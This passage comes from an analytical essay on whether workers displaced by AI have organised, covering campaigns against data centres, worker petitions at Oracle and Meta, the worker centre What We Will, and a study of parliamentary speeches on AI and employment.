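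Of the measures in this section, the bill would come closest to affecting frontier AI, because developers need more computers to train larger models. But the models that already do people's work would keep running, and companies could build abroad. The bill would also have to get past President Trump, who told mayors and governors in August that in their place he would "absolutely want" a big data centre. It shows that a senator can take up the interests of displaced workers even if they haven't organised to ask for it.

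### Have displaced workers organised?

None of these accounts of the data centre campaigns mentions displaced workers as a group. Some must have taken part, but as residents, since a laid-off programmer in Ohio pays for electricity like everyone else.

The same seems to be true of protests aimed at AI itself. On 20 October 2026 the group Irreplaceable organised a national walkout to demand a freeze on AI. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partners, including environmental, youth and women's organisations. One partner, National Nurses United, is a union, and none appears to be a group of people who have lost work to AI. Protesters rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Dozens of students walked out at one college near New York, according to News 12's *Students across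 New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). A student walkout doesn't cost AI companies any money, and no developer has stopped work as a result.

Displaced workers themselves have made a few attempts to organise. In April 2026 more than 600 people whom Oracle had laid off signed a letter asking for higher severance and longer health cover. They claimed that Oracle had used them to train AI systems before dismissing them. Workers in several countries had met in an online channel that grew to hundreds of members (Bansal, 2026, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*). Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters. The workers sent those too, but nothing happened. One organiser said their requests went into a ticketing system and received anonymous replies, so they never found out who could make a decision.

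The Oracle workers passed the second test, at least among former colleagues, by recognising a common interest and acting on it, but they failed the third. Employees who still worked at Meta did slightly better that spring. Over 1,600 signed a petition against software that recorded their keystrokes to train AI, and the company agreed to let them pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time. The concession was small, but Meta still needed their work, whereas Oracle had already decided it could do without its former employees.

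Kaitlin Cort, the organiser who helped the Oracle workers, runs a new group called What We Will. It is the closest thing in these reports to an organisation of displaced workers. It grew out of the Tech Workers Coalition after the layoffs of 2025 and 2026, and describes itself as a worker centre, which helps and mobilises workers without bargaining for a contract. It is starting with tech workers and hopes to take in call-centre staff, journalists and artists. Its demands include better unemployment insurance, a 32-hour week and a say for workers in how AI is governed. The group is already quite class-conscious, as its website refers to white-collar workers "recognizing our shared identity, vulnerability, and solidarity as workers".

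Its programmes were still "in development", however, and it was looking for volunteers and money. In September it and another nonprofit, TechEquity, were surveying tech workers to gather evidence for legislation. The form has a category for recent graduates looking for work, so the survey is at least meant to reach people who never got a first job.

An early plan for the group, the Union of the Future Unemployed, sets out how this might grow into a movement. People would come for help with severance, visas or benefits within hours of losing their jobs. They would stay for the support groups, learn about the politics of AI, and then join campaigns. The sequence resembles the one Marx described, except that a service takes the place of the workplace. That service is also close to what the British unemployed movement did at tribunals, and it provides the kind of selective incentive that Olson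 thought the unemployed lacked. The plan cites official figures showing that only 61% of eligible unemployed people claim benefits, which suggests there is demand for such help.

Under the plan, members who find new jobs are supposed to become organisers in their new workplaces. This is meant to address the turnover that weakened the American councils of the 1930s. It could work if members stay in touch, but someone on probation after months without pay is in a poor position to start a union.

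Funding may be the harder problem. One of the plan's models is the National Domestic Workers Alliance, which raises $28 million a year, 95% of it from foundations. The Alliance has won laws in several states, so an organisation that relies on grants can succeed. But it has to satisfy its funders as well as its members, and displaced workers would have trouble replacing the grants with dues.

### Help designed by others

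Other organisations have far more money. RAISE US, a bipartisan nonprofit that the Associated Press reported on in June 2026, started with more than $500 million for education and training, or at least $500 each if AI displaced a million people. It works mainly with states and large employers rather than the federal government. Training can help someone find a job, but it leaves employers, including RAISE US's partners, to decide how to use AI. It is also not clear that workers want training, since in Golin and Rauh's experiment very bad news about people's jobs made them more interested in unions but not in retraining.

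British charities in the 1930s likewise reached more people than the unemployed movement did, but protest got the 1935 benefit cuts suspended.

Unions and campaign groups also speak to Congress on workers' behalf. Signatories to an Economic Policy Institute statement on AI include two large unions of service and shop workers, several groups that work on employment law, and the National Association of Voice Actors. Voice actors already compete directly with synthetic voices, and this is one of the few cases where workers in that position are represented by an organisation for their own occupation. Most of the other signatories represent people who have jobs or consumers in general.

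### What parliaments talk about

The United States is unusual in letting so many people vote directly on AI infrastructure. In other countries, the third test depends more on parties and parliaments. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches made in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A search for words about AI and automation in each language narrowed these to 19,411. A language model picked out the 5,317 that connected AI with work, and recorded whether each presented AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response it proposed. The model was not given the speaker's party. On 538 speeches that a human coder also classified, the model and the coder agreed 97.8% of the time about whether a speech concerned AI and work.

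Speeches about AI and work are still rare, but their share rose from roughly one in 500 in 2023 to one in 175 in early 2026. The table shows the responses speakers proposed, and a speech could count towards two of them.

| Response | Share of mentions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Investment and adoption | 55.2% | Help for firms, infrastructure, national AI strategies |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Workers' rights, limits on uses of AI, moratoriums, robot taxes |
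| Training | 20.6% | Retraining, lifelong learning, courses in AI |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income |

Politicians hardly mention compensation, the response that economists would most expect. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that people who have lost out to AI may not yet form a stable group large enough for parties to compete over. That fits the American evidence, but politicians may also say little about compensation because unemployment has stayed low, or because many countries already pay unemployment benefit whatever the cause of a dismissal. The sample also excludes speeches that call for higher benefits without mentioning AI.

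Regulation depends less on people having already lost something. The largest topic, at 36.1% of the speeches on regulation, was copyright and the protection of creative work and the media. Safeguards against displacement made up 27.2%, and surveillance and management by algorithm came last, at 13.0%. Writers, musicians and publishers are a small part of any workforce, but they have associations, famous members and an existing body of law to defend. Their prominence may mean that parliaments listen most to occupations that were organised before AI arrived, though Chueri and Törnberg did not test this.

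The parties disagree about whether AI threatens workers. Roughly nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view presented AI as a threat, and regulation was the most common response. Greens also leaned towards seeing a threat but were evenly divided between regulation and investment. Social democrats, traditionally the party of organised labour, mentioned threats and opportunities about equally and on balance favoured investment. Liberals, conservatives and Christian democrats saw mostly opportunity.

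The radical right did too, although earlier research found that workers whose jobs were at risk from automation were more likely to vote for it. Chueri and Törnberg attribute this to its interest in national strength and in not falling behind other countries. On their account, frightened workers may be voting for parties that want AI to spread faster. Displaced workers looking for a party to take up their case would mostly find one on the radical left, which is rarely in government. Governing parties talked more about opportunity than opposition parties did, even after the researchers controlled for ideology.

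The records cover speeches rather than laws, and they end in April 2026, before the American elections. Parties may change their positions if more people lose work. Chueri and Törnberg also think it possible that the public is more uneasy about AI than party positions reflect, though they cannot prove it because the surveys of voters cover different countries and years. The American campaigns against data centres give some support to this idea, since most politicians had welcomed the centres until residents began voting politicians out of office.

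### A coalition of neighbours and a class

The people who stopped data centres share a place, but in Marx's terms they come from several classes. Some own farms and employ workers, and others rent a flat and work for a wage. They resemble Calhoun's weavers more than his factory workers, because they had local ties and something old to defend. They also had a common opponent, which some described in terms that recall Thompson's account of class. An organiser from El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans saw the same people closing their schools for lack of money and giving billions to data centres.

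This coalition has changed more public decisions about AI than any organisation of workers has. It has decided where companies can build, whether they get a tax break and who pays for their electricity, but not what they train their models to do or whether an insurer replaces its claims staff with AI. A company that can't build in one town can look for another, but if enough towns refuse, computing becomes scarcer and more expensive everywhere. Unions in Hollywood and at Politico influenced how employers use AI, but only at companies that had signed contracts with them.

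Marx was familiar with cross-class coalitions, but the workers who won the ten-hours bill with the help of splits among the bourgeoisie already had an organisation and a demand of their own. Displaced workers could try something similar now, because several US states are deciding whether to end their tax exemptions for data centres. Texas forgoes more than $1 billion a year through its exemption, and $1 billion would pay 100,000 people $10,000 each. Schools and rural counties also want that money, and they have lobbyists, elected boards and people who attend meetings.
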